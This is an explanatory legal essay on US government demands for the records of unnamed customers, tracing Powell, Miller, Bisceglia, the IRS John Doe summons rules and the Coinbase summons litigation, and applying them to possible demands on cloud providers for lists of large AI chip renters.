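# Government demands for the records of unnamed cloud and compute customers

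## What a demand for unnamed customers' records is, and the legal rules it starts from

Governments often order companies to hand over records about their customers. Usually the order names the customer, such as when a tax auditor who doubts one person's return demands the account records from that person's bank. A class demand is an order for the records of every customer who shares some stated characteristic, and it names none of them because the government does not yet know who they are. Much of the law on such demands comes from the United States, where it rests on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and on statutes that let agencies demand records.

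If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is auditing one bitcoin trader, it can ask the trader's exchange for that person's account records. In 2016 it asked Coinbase, a large American exchange, for the records of every US customer who had traded virtual currency over three years, about 500,000 people. The IRS suspected that many of them had not reported their gains, but it did not know which ones.

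Demands for records in the AI chip trade have so far mostly been of the ordinary kind. US prosecutors investigating smuggling to China sent subpoenas to the chip designer Nvidia in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling probes*. They treated Nvidia as a witness and asked about particular companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm. A class demand might instead ask a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, to list every customer that had rented more than 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

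A government might want that list to learn who could be building the most capable AI models. Training one occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so the biggest renters include the companies that could be doing it. Export controls are a more immediate reason. Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries' data centers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to any data center that will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100s. Such a limit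 has little effect unless somebody knows who the renters are and who owns them.

### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

US authorities can compel a company to produce records in several ways. These ways differ mainly in when a judge first sees the demand and how much suspicion the judge expects.

The administrative subpoena is the easiest demand to obtain because the agency writes it itself. Labor inspectors, trade regulators and tax officials have this power, and the IRS calls its version a summons. If the company refuses, the agency generally has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and a judge reviews it only then. If the company complies without objecting, the subpoena may never be reviewed by anyone outside the agency.

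A grand jury subpoena requires slightly more, because there must be a criminal investigation. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. It is formally a check on the prosecutor's demands to a company, but in practice it may have little to do with them. In the case that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Miller* (1976), a court clerk issued blank subpoenas and the prosecutor's office filled them in. The subpoenas ordered two bank presidents to appear 19 days before the grand jury met.

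The next category is orders that a judge must approve before the company receives them, but on a weaker showing than a warrant requires. Federal law provides one such order for phone and internet companies' records. The IRS's John Doe summons, which demands records about a group of unnamed people, is another. A federal judge must first find a reasonable basis for believing that the group may have broken the tax laws.

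The warrant is the hardest to get. A judge or magistrate must approve it in advance, and only on probable cause, which means roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe precisely what officers may search and take. But once officers have a warrant, they can seize the evidence without going back to court to enforce the demand.

### What an agency has to show

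The basic test for an agency summons comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964). The IRS had summoned Max Powell, president of the William Penn Laundry, to produce records behind the company's tax returns for 1958 and 1959. It had already examined those returns once, and the three-year limit for claiming more tax had passed, except in a case of fraud. Powell asked why the agency suspected fraud, but the agent would not tell him. A federal appeals court sided with Powell and required the IRS to have facts that might make a reasonable person suspect fraud, but the Supreme Court reversed.

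Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, set four conditions for enforcing an IRS summons. The investigation must have a legitimate purpose, the records must be ones that *may* be relevant to it, the IRS must not already hold the information, and it must have followed the steps that the tax code prescribes. The IRS does not need probable cause. Harlan reasoned that if the agency had to prove its suspicion first, it would end up litigating the question it was trying to investigate. A judge can still refuse to enforce a summons issued for an improper purpose, such as harassing a taxpayer or pressing him to settle some other dispute, but the taxpayer has to prove the abuse. Three justices dissented. William O. Douglas, who wrote for them, would have made the agency satisfy a judge that it was not reopening closed years capriciously.

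The four conditions don't require a named target, and in 1975 the Supreme Court confirmed that the IRS could issue a summons before it had a particular person in view. This weakens the protection that Harlan left in place, the chance to argue in court that the agency is abusing its power. Powell could use it because he knew about the summons, had a lawyer and got a hearing. If a summons covers half a million unnamed people, none of them knows to come to court. Congress addressed this problem for tax cases by requiring the IRS to go before a judge first.

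Other agencies work under an even looser standard, which grew out of two cases about companies' own conduct. In the first, the Supreme Court's *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling* (1946), the official who enforced the federal wage law had subpoenaed newspaper publishers for all records of each employee's hours and pay since October 1938. The subpoenas also covered records showing whether the papers did business across state lines. The publishers argued that the government first had to show that the wage law applied to them. One of them sold only about 278 of its 23,000 daily copies outside New Jersey.

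The Court disagreed and relaxed the Fourth Amendment's two main requirements for subpoenas. Probable cause is not needed if Congress authorized the investigation, the purpose is one that Congress may pursue, and the documents are relevant. The requirement of precise description is met if the subpoena specifies documents in a way that is "adequate, but not excessive, for the purposes of the relevant inquiry". The justices acknowledged that an official's inquiry could still be expensive, disrupt a business, and turn into persecution "when carried beyond reason".

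The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had ordered two companies to report on how they were obeying an earlier court decree. It had no evidence that they were disobeying. The companies called the order a fishing expedition, and the Court was willing to assume that it was one. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. So even "official curiosity" can justify a demand for information if the agency has authority to ask, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

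For a class demand, this comes fairly close to letting an agency ask for anything, but there are limits. The justices repeated that a demand can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter under inquiry, that it exceeds the agency's power. They also expected a company to try negotiating with the agency before objecting in court, and they held it against the two companies that neither had asked for a narrower order. Their reasoning relied heavily on the idea that corporations have less claim to privacy than people do, which makes sense when an agency is investigating how a salt company behaves but is much weaker when the agency uses a company's files to learn about its customers.

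### Why customers usually cannot object

The government can rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

After firefighters found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in Mitch Miller's Georgia warehouse, federal agents subpoenaed his two banks for all records of his accounts over nearly four months. The banks complied without telling him, and prosecutors used copies of his checks at trial. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and the evidence should be excluded. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that he had no standing to challenge them because the records belonged to the banks, so it did not decide whether the subpoenas were defective. It reasoned that anyone who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass the information to the government, even if he assumed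 it would be used only for a limited purpose. The Court said the banks' failure to notify Miller was "without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be".

Three years later, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to telephones in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A woman in Baltimore was getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police traced a suspect, Michael Lee Smith, through his car, and the phone company agreed to record the numbers dialed from his home, though the police had no warrant. The record showed a call to the victim, and Smith argued that recording the numbers was a search. The majority held that it was not, because Smith had to give the company the numbers to place his calls and so had "assumed the risk" that it would reveal them.

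Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought this idea of risk made no sense, because assuming a risk requires a choice, and a person who needs a telephone has no real choice about giving the company a number. He also saw no reason why telling a company something for one purpose should mean telling the government. His objection applies easily to cloud computing, where a customer cannot rent a machine without creating payment and usage records.

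The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it refused to apply the doctrine to records of where a person's phone has been. Invoices for rented chips are much more like Miller's deposit slips than like location records, so the doctrine probably still covers them. But in a footnote in *Miller*, the majority stressed that the government had used "narrowly directed" subpoenas for one man's accounts, and it left open the case of a wide-ranging inquiry, under unreviewed executive discretion, into intimate parts of people's lives. A class demand for bank records could come close to such an inquiry, but a demand for a list of companies that rent a lot of chips seems far from one.

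Congress can protect customers' records by statute where the Fourth Amendment does not, and it has done so for some tax, bank and phone records.

### Probable cause and particularity when nobody has a name

Where the Fourth Amendment does apply, the government normally needs a warrant, and the two requirements that *Oklahoma Press* relaxed return at full strength.

The usual definition of probable cause comes from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), in which the Supreme Court told magistrates to use practical common sense and decide whether the facts show "a fair probability" that officers will find contraband or evidence of a crime in a "particular place". This standard is well short of proof, and the Court attached no percentage to it. Particularity, the requirement of precise description, exists because of the general warrants of the eighteenth century, which let officials search more or less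 wherever they liked.

Probable cause and particularity are both harder to apply when the target is a group. Suppose an exchange has 10,000 customers and the tax agency has solid evidence that 500 of them are cheating. The exchange's database almost certainly contains evidence of a crime, but the chance for any one customer is 5 percent. Whether there is probable cause therefore depends on whether the "particular place" is the whole database or each account in it, and the definition in *Gates* does not settle that. Particularity has a similar problem. "All customers who traded more than $20,000 in 2015" is precise enough that a clerk could produce the list without using any judgment, but it could still include thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not decide how the two requirements apply to a search for unknown people and sent that question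 back to the court of appeals.

### Four questions for every demand

The tests differ from one instrument to the next, but four facts about a class demand do most of the work in deciding whether it stands:

1. How does the demand define the group? A name does this job in an ordinary subpoena. In a class demand the description has to do it, and a trait that suggests wrongdoing is easier to defend than one that merely marks out a large customer.
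2. What suspicion has the government shown, and does it attach to the group as a whole or to each member? Renting 750 chips is lawful for most customers, so size alone says little about guilt.
3. Which records does the government take? A list of names and addresses is a much smaller intrusion than every transaction and message on the account, and a court can often cut the second down to the first.
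4. Who can object, and when? The company receives the order and can fight it, but it may prefer to comply. The customers have more at stake, and they may not learn of the demand until the government already has their records.

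## Worn $100 bills at a Kentucky bank, and the US law on John Doe summonses

On November 6 and 16, 1970, the Commercial Bank of Middlesboro, Kentucky, made deposits at the Cincinnati branch of the Federal Reserve that each included $20,000 in $100 bills. The bills were "paper thin" and falling apart, as if they had been stored for years in poor conditions. The branch destroyed them and reported the deposits to the IRS. It had received only 218 such bills from the bank in the previous 11 months, and these two deposits contained 400. The IRS suspected that someone had never paid tax on the money, but the bank employees its agent interviewed couldn't say who had brought it in.

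The agent then served a summons on Bisceglia, an executive vice president of the bank, for any records that would show who had deposited the bills. Bisceglia refused. A federal trial judge ordered him to comply, but narrowed the summons to one month of deposit slips for cash deposits of $20,000, or of $5,000 or more that involved $100 bills. An appeals court threw out the summons because it read the tax code as allowing one only when the IRS already knows which taxpayer it is interested in. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to restore the trial judge's narrowed order.

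Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, started from the wording of the tax code. One provision requires the IRS to inquire after "all persons" who may owe tax, and the next lets it summon records to determine "the liability of any person". Neither requires the IRS to name the taxpayer. Burger also thought the appeals court's rule was unworkable, since nobody can investigate a suspicious deposit if he must first find out who made it, and a person hiding income may well use a false name. He conceded that the deposit might have an innocent explanation, because some people hide cash when they fear banks. He also took seriously the bank's worry that the IRS would go on "fishing expeditions" through depositors' affairs, but answered that the IRS can't enforce a summons by itself and has to ask a court.

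Justice Harry Blackmun joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Lewis Powell, to stress that the decision was narrow. One person or business had almost certainly made both deposits, and the IRS was investigating that depositor, not "researching some general problem". Blackmun left open whether the IRS could use a John Doe summons when it was investigating neither a particular taxpayer nor an ascertainable group.

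Justice Potter Stewart, joined by William O. Douglas, dissented. He thought the majority had merged the IRS's broad duty to look around the country for people who owe tax with its much narrower power to summon records. He read the law as allowing a summons only in an investigation of a particular person. An odd transaction did not meet that requirement, he argued, and thousands of transactions every day look odd from a tax point of view. Stewart also pointed out that the summons, even after the judge had narrowed it, would probably reveal other customers who had deposited large sums in the same month. He saw no protection in a court hearing "unless the federal courts are provided with a measurable standard".

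In his dissent, Stewart accepted some John Doe summonses. He approved of earlier decisions that let the IRS get the client lists of tax preparers it had already caught preparing inaccurate sample returns. He also approved of a decision that stopped the IRS from getting the names of an oil company's lessees, which it had sought on the theory that such people commonly have tax problems. He disagreed with the majority about whether a strange deposit alone is more like the tax preparer cases or the lessee case.

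### What Congress required in 1976

The next year Congress kept the power but gave judges a standard to apply. Its reports on the bill cited *Bisceglia* and a 1971 decision in which the Supreme Court had refused to let an employee contest a summons for his employer's records. Both reports expressed concern that existing law might "unreasonably infringe on the civil rights of taxpayers", as the Supreme Court recounted in *Tiffany Fine Arts, Inc. v. United States* (1985).

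For customers whom the IRS can name, Congress's remedy was notice. The IRS must tell them about the summons within three days of serving it, and they then have 20 days to ask a court to quash it. This cannot work for people whom nobody has identified, so Congress had a judge stand in for them. Under section 7609(f) of the tax code, which OpenJurist's *Special procedures for third-party summonses* reproduces in full, the IRS may serve a John Doe summons only after it establishes in court that:

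1. the summons is part of an investigation into one person in particular or into an "ascertainable group";
2. the agency has a reasonable basis for thinking that this person or group may have broken a tax law, or may be going to; and
3. it cannot readily get the information, including the people's identities, from anyone else.

An ascertainable group is one that the IRS can describe by what its members did. *Special Procedures for John Doe Summonses* (2025), a section of the IRS's staff manual, includes short model descriptions, such as everybody who sold metal to a certain dealer in 2018 or all members of a barter exchange over two years. The description has to separate the group from the general public, but the group can be large.

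The IRS also has to show that it can't readily get the names elsewhere, such as from its own files, public directories or a state agency. Inconvenience may not be enough, so it must show that the alternative is impractical, for example by counting the extra hours it would take. If public sources cover only part of the group, it must show that they are incomplete. The requirement is usually easy to meet when the group's members are hiding something, because the hiding is why the IRS lacks the names.

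### How much suspicion is enough

The second requirement, a reasonable basis, is the hardest to meet. The IRS's manual describes two ways to meet it. The agency can show that the group took part in a transaction the IRS has already decided breaks the tax rules, or that its members did something that makes underreporting likely.

Sometimes the transaction alone is suspicious enough to justify a summons. Suppose a county sells bonds as tax-exempt to build housing, then puts the money into investments that earn taxable interest. The IRS can demand the bondholders' names without checking how any of them filed, because they relied on a tax position the IRS has rejected. The manual treats a run of large deposits in badly worn bills the same way, which is roughly the Middlesboro case.

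Selling scrap metal or giving things to a university is not suspicious, so the IRS expects its staff to support a summons in these cases with numbers. Both the metal and university examples meet this standard. In the metal example, investigators had already examined 40 people who sold to the dealer in earlier years, and 30 had underreported their income. Metal dealers also don't have to report these payments to the IRS, so the agency had no easy way to detect other sellers who had done the same. In the university example, 140 of 160 known donors had overvalued their gifts.

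The manual gives a trade association as an example of a group that the IRS has no reasonable basis to suspect. In the example, the IRS has checked enough members to know that 6 percent file no tax returns, but that is about the national rate, and the members share no financial activity that bears on tax. The agency also should not normally use a John Doe summons on people who share only a political belief or a professional membership.

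For cases between these examples, the IRS offers a rough guide. If no common transaction points to noncompliance, a sample in which at least 50 percent of people broke the rules indicates "a high degree of noncompliance". A summons is harder to justify below that rate, though the agency says 50 percent is not a strict cutoff. Because the test applies to the group, not each member, a summons that just meets the guide could expose as many taxpayers who followed the rules as taxpayers who broke them.

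Judges have accepted less than this. The House committee that wrote the 1976 provision required only a transaction that suggested "the possibility" of misreported tax, because it did not want to burden the IRS unduly. Government lawyers relied on that passage in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Ex Parte Petition for Leave to Serve "John Doe" Summons* (2024), which sought to identify the clients of Trident Trust, a group of companies that sets up offshore trusts and corporations. They also cited a federal appeals court that had approved a summons to a barter exchange because members of other exchanges had often misreported such trades. Another appeals court had accepted an agent's testimony that barter transactions were "inherently susceptible" to tax error. So the 50 percent figure is probably the agency's advice on which cases are safe to bring, not the legal minimum.

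### The 2019 sentence on narrow tailoring

In the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, Congress amended section 7609(f) to bar the IRS from issuing a John Doe summons unless the information it seeks is "narrowly tailored to information that pertains to the failure (or potential failure)" of the group to obey the tax laws that the agency has identified. This limits which of the group's records the IRS can take, while the section's first three requirements mostly concern who is in the group and why the IRS suspects them.

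The IRS tells its staff that the new sentence is a condition on the three requirements, not a fourth requirement. The wording gives this view some support, because the agency must establish the three requirements in a court proceeding, while the new sentence restrains the agency directly and doesn't mention a court. If that reading were right, a judge might have less reason to examine the list of records before approving a summons, and the company that received it would have to do so instead. In practice, the Justice Department still argues to the judge that the summons meets the condition, under a separate heading after the three requirements.

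The Trident petition shows how loosely the government can read "narrowly tailored". Government lawyers described the summons as tailored to the identity of clients who might have broken the law, but the records they listed went well beyond names. The list included Trident's database entries on those clients, the files it kept to verify who they were, account activity, records of all services provided, and notes of communications with them. An auditor looking for hidden offshore income would, however, have a use for most of these records.

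### From an agent's request to a judge's order

Only senior IRS officials on a fixed list can issue a John Doe summons. An agent who wants one sends a written request and a draft summons to the IRS's local lawyers, who prepare a letter setting out the law and the facts. The agency's national legal office must approve the letter before it goes to the Justice Department. The Justice Department then petitions a federal judge in the district where the company is based or does business.

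The proceeding is *ex parte*, meaning that only the government takes part, not the company or its customers. The statute directs the judge to decide solely on the petition and supporting sworn statements. The government can appeal a refusal. If the judge approves the summons, the company can still withhold the records and make the IRS go back to court to enforce it, as with any other summons.

The IRS does not have to notify the customers, but they may learn of the summons much later from the company. If the company and the agency have not settled the matter six months after service, the time limits for taxing and prosecuting the customers for the years in question stop running, and the company must tell them.

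A company willing to cooperate might ask the IRS for a summons it can show its customers, without involving a court. IRS staff call this a "friendly" summons, and the IRS manual forbids it in John Doe cases, even if the company makes it a condition of cooperating. A company has good reason to want a court-approved summons, because the law protects it from customers' lawsuits if it discloses records in good faith reliance on a court order.

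The IRS also has a rule that follows Blackmun's distinction between investigating and researching. By the time it asks for a John Doe summons, it should have identified a specific compliance problem and be ready to investigate the people whose names come back. Research can be a secondary purpose but not the main one. The rule would bar the tax equivalent of a government demanding the names of the largest renters of AI chips only to find out who they are.

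### When the company is under investigation too

These rules have one large exception. Tiffany Fine Arts was a holding company whose subsidiaries promoted tax shelters. One shelter involved licenses to distribute the Pedi-Pulsor, a device that moved bedridden patients' legs to prevent blood clots. In 1981 an IRS agent, without first going to a judge, summoned Tiffany's financial statements and the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of the people who had bought the licenses. Tiffany offered the records with the names blacked out and argued that the IRS was really investigating the licensees, so it needed a John Doe summons.

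The agent admitted that he might well look into the licensees later, but said he also needed their names to check Tiffany's own returns. In 1985 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the IRS. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that Congress had worried that companies with no stake in the matter might hand over their customers' records without objecting. A company under investigation has its own reasons to resist, as Tiffany had. So the IRS can skip section 7609(f), even if its main goal is to find the customers, as long as it is legitimately investigating the company it summons and everything it asks for is relevant to that investigation.

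Tiffany objected that the IRS could now avoid the John Doe rules just by announcing that it was investigating the company. Marshall answered that a judge who found the investigation was not real could refuse to enforce the summons. A trial judge did something similar in *United States v. Gertner* (1995), rejecting the agency's account of its "purported probe" and refusing enforcement. But this check works only if the company contests the summons. Marshall admitted that a company might comply instead, and that the IRS might then get information relevant only to the unnamed customers. He said that Congress had not tried to guarantee an opponent in every case, and that it was not the Court's job to fix a problem that had not troubled Congress.

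The IRS tells its staff to consider this route before they seek a John Doe summons. The route would make it easier for the IRS to get the names of a cloud company's customers if the company itself were a suspect.

### What approvals look like in practice

The Trident petition went to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota on December 17, 2024. The court's two-page approval, *Order Granting Ex Parte Petition for Leave to Serve "John Doe" Summons*, was filed the next day. On December 23 a Manhattan judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved summonses to 13 more organizations (*Order Granting Ex Parte Petition for Leave to Serve "John Doe" Summonses*, 2024). These included FedEx, UPS, Citibank and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which might have records of parcels or payments between Trident and its American clients. Apart from one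 Trident affiliate, the government accused none of the 13 of wrongdoing (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *IRS Obtains Court Order Authorizing "John Doe" Summonses*).

In January 2025, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia approved three more summonses to Trident companies (*In the Matter of the Tax Liabilities of John Does*, 2025). All three courts found that the government had met the original requirements and that the summonses were narrowly tailored. None gave reasons for the second finding beyond restating the statute.

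The IRS based its petition partly on what Trident sold. Trident advertised ways to keep ownership confidential, and three people who worked for it or on its behalf appeared as founders of 3,845 companies in Panama. The IRS also described seven American clients who had hidden assets with Trident's help, but it had learned about at least five of them because they came forward under a voluntary disclosure program. These confessions can show that Trident was useful to tax evaders, but not how many of its clients were evaders. The argument for a reasonable basis therefore rested mostly on the nature of the services.

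Evidence from one John Doe summons can support the suspicion needed for another. Some of the evidence here came from an earlier summons to a New York firm that had arranged offshore entities for its clients through a business that later became part of Trident.

A second approval, from December 2024, involved a group that looks much less suspicious, since its members were paid for lawful and ordinary work. JustAnswer runs a website where people pay to put questions to doctors, lawyers and other professionals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Authorizes Service of John Doe Summons*, a federal judge in California let the IRS ask for the identities of the people whom the site had paid to answer questions from 2017 to 2020. Gizmodo's *IRS Signals a Coming Crackdown on Gig Workers* reported that the summons covered those who had earned $5,000 or more in any one year. Court Watch's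 *The Tax Man Cometh* reported that the request followed investigations of five of the site's experts. That is a much smaller sample than the 40 and 160 in the manual's examples.

The orders are not always so brief. In September 2021 a magistrate judge in Minnesota approved a summons to MoneyGram, a money transfer company, for records of payments linked to Panama Offshore Legal Services, which helped clients hide what they owned. Tax Notes' *IRS Allowed to Serve John Doe Summons on MoneyGram* (2021) reproduces the order. The IRS had filed an 88-page declaration and 113 exhibits, and the judge drew on them to address each requirement. On tailoring, he noted that the Panamanian firm told its customers to pay through MoneyGram, and that the summons covered only transfers that involved the firm or an associate and had one end in the United States.

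Even so, he had heard only from the government. Coinbase and another cryptocurrency exchange, Kraken, fought their summonses, and the judges in those cases looked much harder at which records the IRS needed.

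## Coinbase, 2016 to 2017: narrowing a demand that covered about 500,000 customers

On November 17, 2016, government lawyers asked a federal court in San Francisco to approve a John Doe summons to Coinbase, then the largest US exchange for trading bitcoin against dollars. The summons covered every US taxpayer who had made a virtual currency transaction between 2013 and 2015, a group that included nearly all of Coinbase's American customers. Thirteen days later, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the summons met the three statutory requirements and approved it.

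The IRS wanted nine categories of records, which Corley listed in a July 2017 order in *United States v. Coinbase, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The first was each customer's full profile, including security settings, devices and payment methods, and the second was the checks Coinbase had run to verify the customer's identity. The IRS also asked for powers of attorney, every transaction and the person on the other side of it, payments processed for merchants, account statements, and records of money moved in or out by any method. The last two categories were all correspondence with the customer and every alert from Coinbase's system for detecting money laundering.

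Estimates of how many people the summons covered vary. Three committee chairs in Congress, who objected to it in May 2017, put the number at half a million. Fortune (2017) reported more than a million accounts, and Corley thought it was probably hundreds of thousands of users.

### What the IRS had to go on

The government's first argument for suspicion, in the Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Ex Parte Petition* (2016), started with three tax evaders whom IRS agent David Utzke had interviewed. Two were companies with Coinbase accounts that had tried to disguise bitcoin transactions as technology expenses. The third taxpayer had moved income to a tax haven and used virtual currency to bring it home unnoticed. The government also argued more generally that most virtual currency trades were not reported to the IRS, that the trades were fairly anonymous, and that some people saw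 bitcoin as a way to avoid tax.

Coinbase refused to comply, and in March 2017 the government went back to court. The government cited Coinbase's claim to have served 5.9 million customers and exchanged $6 billion in bitcoin, while only 800 to 900 people a year had reported a transaction that looked related to bitcoin, according to the enforcement order that Corley issued that November, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase* (2017). An IRS analyst had counted those people by searching electronic copies of Form 8949, where taxpayers list gains and losses on property, for 18 variations on terms such as "Bitcoin" and "BTC".

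These figures cover different groups of people. The 5.9 million came from Coinbase's website and counted customers in 33 countries. Utzke had given the total as 3.2 million four months earlier, so many of these customers had probably joined after 2015. The count of 800 to 900 left out the roughly one in six taxpayers who file on paper, and anyone who reported bitcoin on another form or in words that the search missed.

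Later in the case, Coinbase counted 14,355 accounts that had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 of bitcoin in one of the three years, which allowed a better comparison. Even if different people had reported bitcoin each year and every one of them had owned one of these accounts, there would be at most 2,700 of them. That leaves more than 11,000 large accounts whose owners the search did not find. Corley relied partly on this comparison, and it is a good reason to think that many of Coinbase's larger customers weren't reporting.

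The evidence is much weaker for any one customer. A customer who bought $20,000 of bitcoin and moved it to his own wallet had no gain to report, and one who sold at a loss owed no tax on the sale. Coinbase pointed out that the price of bitcoin fell over 2014 and 2015. Corley replied that nobody had shown that customers lost money so consistently that they had no profits in any of the three years.

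The IRS also hadn't checked a sample of Coinbase's customers to see how many were cheating. It had done so in an older case that the government cited in its defense, according to Tax Notes' *Government Responds to Coinbase Customer's Opposition to Summons* (2017). Investigators examined 115 people who held large certificates of deposit at a bank in Buffalo, found that 107 had underreported their interest, and used that result to get the names of similar customers at a Boston bank.

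In her July order, Corley wrote that the reporting gap argument "proves too much". Everyone knows that people underreport their taxes, she reasoned, so the IRS could use the same argument to demand every American's bank records. In November she accepted the gap as sufficient. By then the IRS was asking about far fewer people, and the government only had to make a "minimal" showing of a legitimate purpose.

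One customer, identified in the case as John Doe 4, argued that narrowing the demand did not answer his objection. He said that trading a lot of bitcoin was no more suspicious than trading a little, and that the IRS still could not name any method of evasion these customers shared. Corley answered that the IRS doesn't need probable cause, or even reasonable suspicion, to enforce a summons. She stated the *Powell* test correctly but conceded much of his point. The IRS had narrowed its demand without learning anything new about whether the remaining customers had broken the law.

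### From about 500,000 customers to 14,355

The IRS narrowed the demand itself. It negotiated with Coinbase from March to July 2017 and learned that most customers made only a few small trades. On July 6 it told the court that it was dropping everyone who had only bought and held bitcoin, everyone whose payments Coinbase had already reported on a standard tax form, and some people whose identities it already knew. Of the remaining customers, it kept those with at least $20,000 in one type of transaction (buying, selling, sending or receiving) in any one year.

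The narrowed demand covered 14,355 account holders, about 3 percent of the original 500,000, and 8.9 million transactions. The IRS also dropped three of its nine categories of records: merchant payments, money moved in and out of accounts, and money laundering alerts.

The first two exclusions each had a specific reason. Someone who never sells has no gain on a sale, and the IRS can't demand information it already has. An IRS agent later called the exclusion for buying and holding "flawed" in the case against Kraken, another exchange, because a currency sometimes splits in two, and a holder who receives the new coins can owe tax without selling anything. Interest from lending coins is also taxable, and lending can look like holding.

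The $20,000 threshold instead picks out customers by how much they transacted. Coinbase could apply it with a database query, without judging who looked suspicious, and the IRS could concentrate on the accounts where unpaid tax was likely to be larger.

But the threshold measures how much money passed through an account, which can differ greatly from profit. A customer who bought bitcoin for $19,800 and sold it for $20,000 was in the group despite gaining only $200. Coinbase's head of internal audit found that 6,178 of the accounts, or 43 percent, had sold, sent and received less than $60,000 in total over the three years, an average of less than $20,000 a year, according to CoinDesk's *14,000 Coinbase Customers Could Be Affected by IRS Tax Summons* (2017).

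Coinbase called the narrowing arbitrary. Corley disagreed, because the IRS had based it on what it learned in the negotiations. She didn't require the IRS to show that customers above the cutoff were more likely to cheat than those below it.

The government also argued that demands on this scale had been made before. In an earlier project on offshore credit cards, a single summons to MasterCard had produced more than 1.7 million transaction records on over 230,000 accounts. This is a good answer to objections about size, but the MasterCard summons covered cards issued by banks in certain offshore jurisdictions. Keeping money there is at least some sign of a wish to hide it, unlike trading $20,000 of bitcoin on an American exchange.

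### Objecting without giving a name

Jeffrey Berns, a lawyer, was the first customer to challenge the summons. He asked the court to quash it in December 2016. The government then withdrew its request for his records, saying that the IRS no longer needed them because it now knew his name, and that his motion was moot. Any customer who came forward under his own name could lose his right to object in the same way.

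Berns's law firm then represented customers who wanted to object anonymously. When the IRS introduced its threshold, the summons no longer covered John Does 1 and 2, and they dropped out. A third customer could not tell whether it covered him, so Corley denied his request to join the case. John Doe 4 showed that the summons still covered his records. He had offered to identify himself if the government promised not to drop him from the summons, but the government apparently refused.

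The government argued that only Coinbase could contest the summons. Corley agreed that customers could not reopen her original approval, but she let John Doe 4 oppose enforcement. She objected to deciding the case "without ever hearing from the very people whose records the IRS seeks". She also reasoned that Coinbase might not make his arguments, because its interest was in its profits and valuation and his was in the records.

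Some of his arguments were his own. Tax Notes' *Coinbase Customer Opposes IRS Summons Enforcement* (2017) shows that he relied heavily on a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, published two months before the IRS went to court. The report found that the IRS had given taxpayers too little guidance on virtual currency and had no method for measuring how many broke the rules. He argued from this that the IRS was using the summons for research. He also quoted a government lawyer, who had told the court that the IRS "isn't going to just go after all of these people" but would first find out who they were and whether they had filed returns, then decide whether to look further.

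This is a fairly accurate description of how a class demand works, and Corley did not treat it as an admission that the IRS was doing research. She contrasted the case with one from the 1970s, in which a court refused to enforce an IRS summons to Humble Oil for information about people who had granted it leases. In that case, an agent had testified that the summons was meant to speed up research, and that Humble's lessors were not thought more likely than other oil companies' lessors to break the tax rule in question. In the Coinbase case, the IRS had said it was checking whether people had paid their tax, and the reporting gap supported its suspicion. Corley added that poor guidance did not make trading tax-free, and she found no specific evidence of harassment.

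### Asking in phases

The IRS was less successful in getting the types of records it wanted. Corley's order of November 28, 2017 allowed the IRS to obtain each customer's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, along with account statements and transaction logs that included the names of the people on the other side of each trade. She denied it passport copies, identity checks, wallet addresses, correspondence and agreements that gave someone else control of an account.

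Corley reasoned that the IRS should ask its questions in order, starting with whether a customer had a taxable gain. If he did not, his emails with Coinbase could not matter to a tax investigation. If he did, the IRS would need a copy of his passport only if it doubted who he was. Government lawyers told her they had asked for everything at once to avoid having to come back to court. Corley was unconvinced because, with more than 10,000 people involved, she thought courts had to stop the government from collecting "thousands and thousands of personal records unnecessarily". If the IRS needed more on someone, it could send a new summons that named him.

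This second step would restore the notice that customers lose under a John Doe summons. The first step is still intrusive because it gave the IRS three years of financial activity for every customer in the group, an average of about 620 transactions each, before the agency knew whether any of them owed tax.

The government attacked this approach a few years later in its dispute with Kraken, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States of America v. Payward Ventures, Inc* (2023) describes. It made three main objections:

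1. The statute does not call for phases, and sending several summonses to the same company would be slow and burdensome.
2. The time limit for claiming more tax keeps running between phases, because it pauses only while a company is producing records under a summons.
3. Basic records are often not enough to answer the first question. Many people trade on several exchanges, and IRS audits have sometimes found ten or more, so one exchange's records may show a sale without showing what the seller paid for the coins.

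The second objection has some merit. The IRS could ordinarily have claimed more tax on a 2013 return filed in April 2014 only until April 2017, three months before it narrowed its summons. That delay came from the fight over the first summons, though, and a second phase could only add to it.

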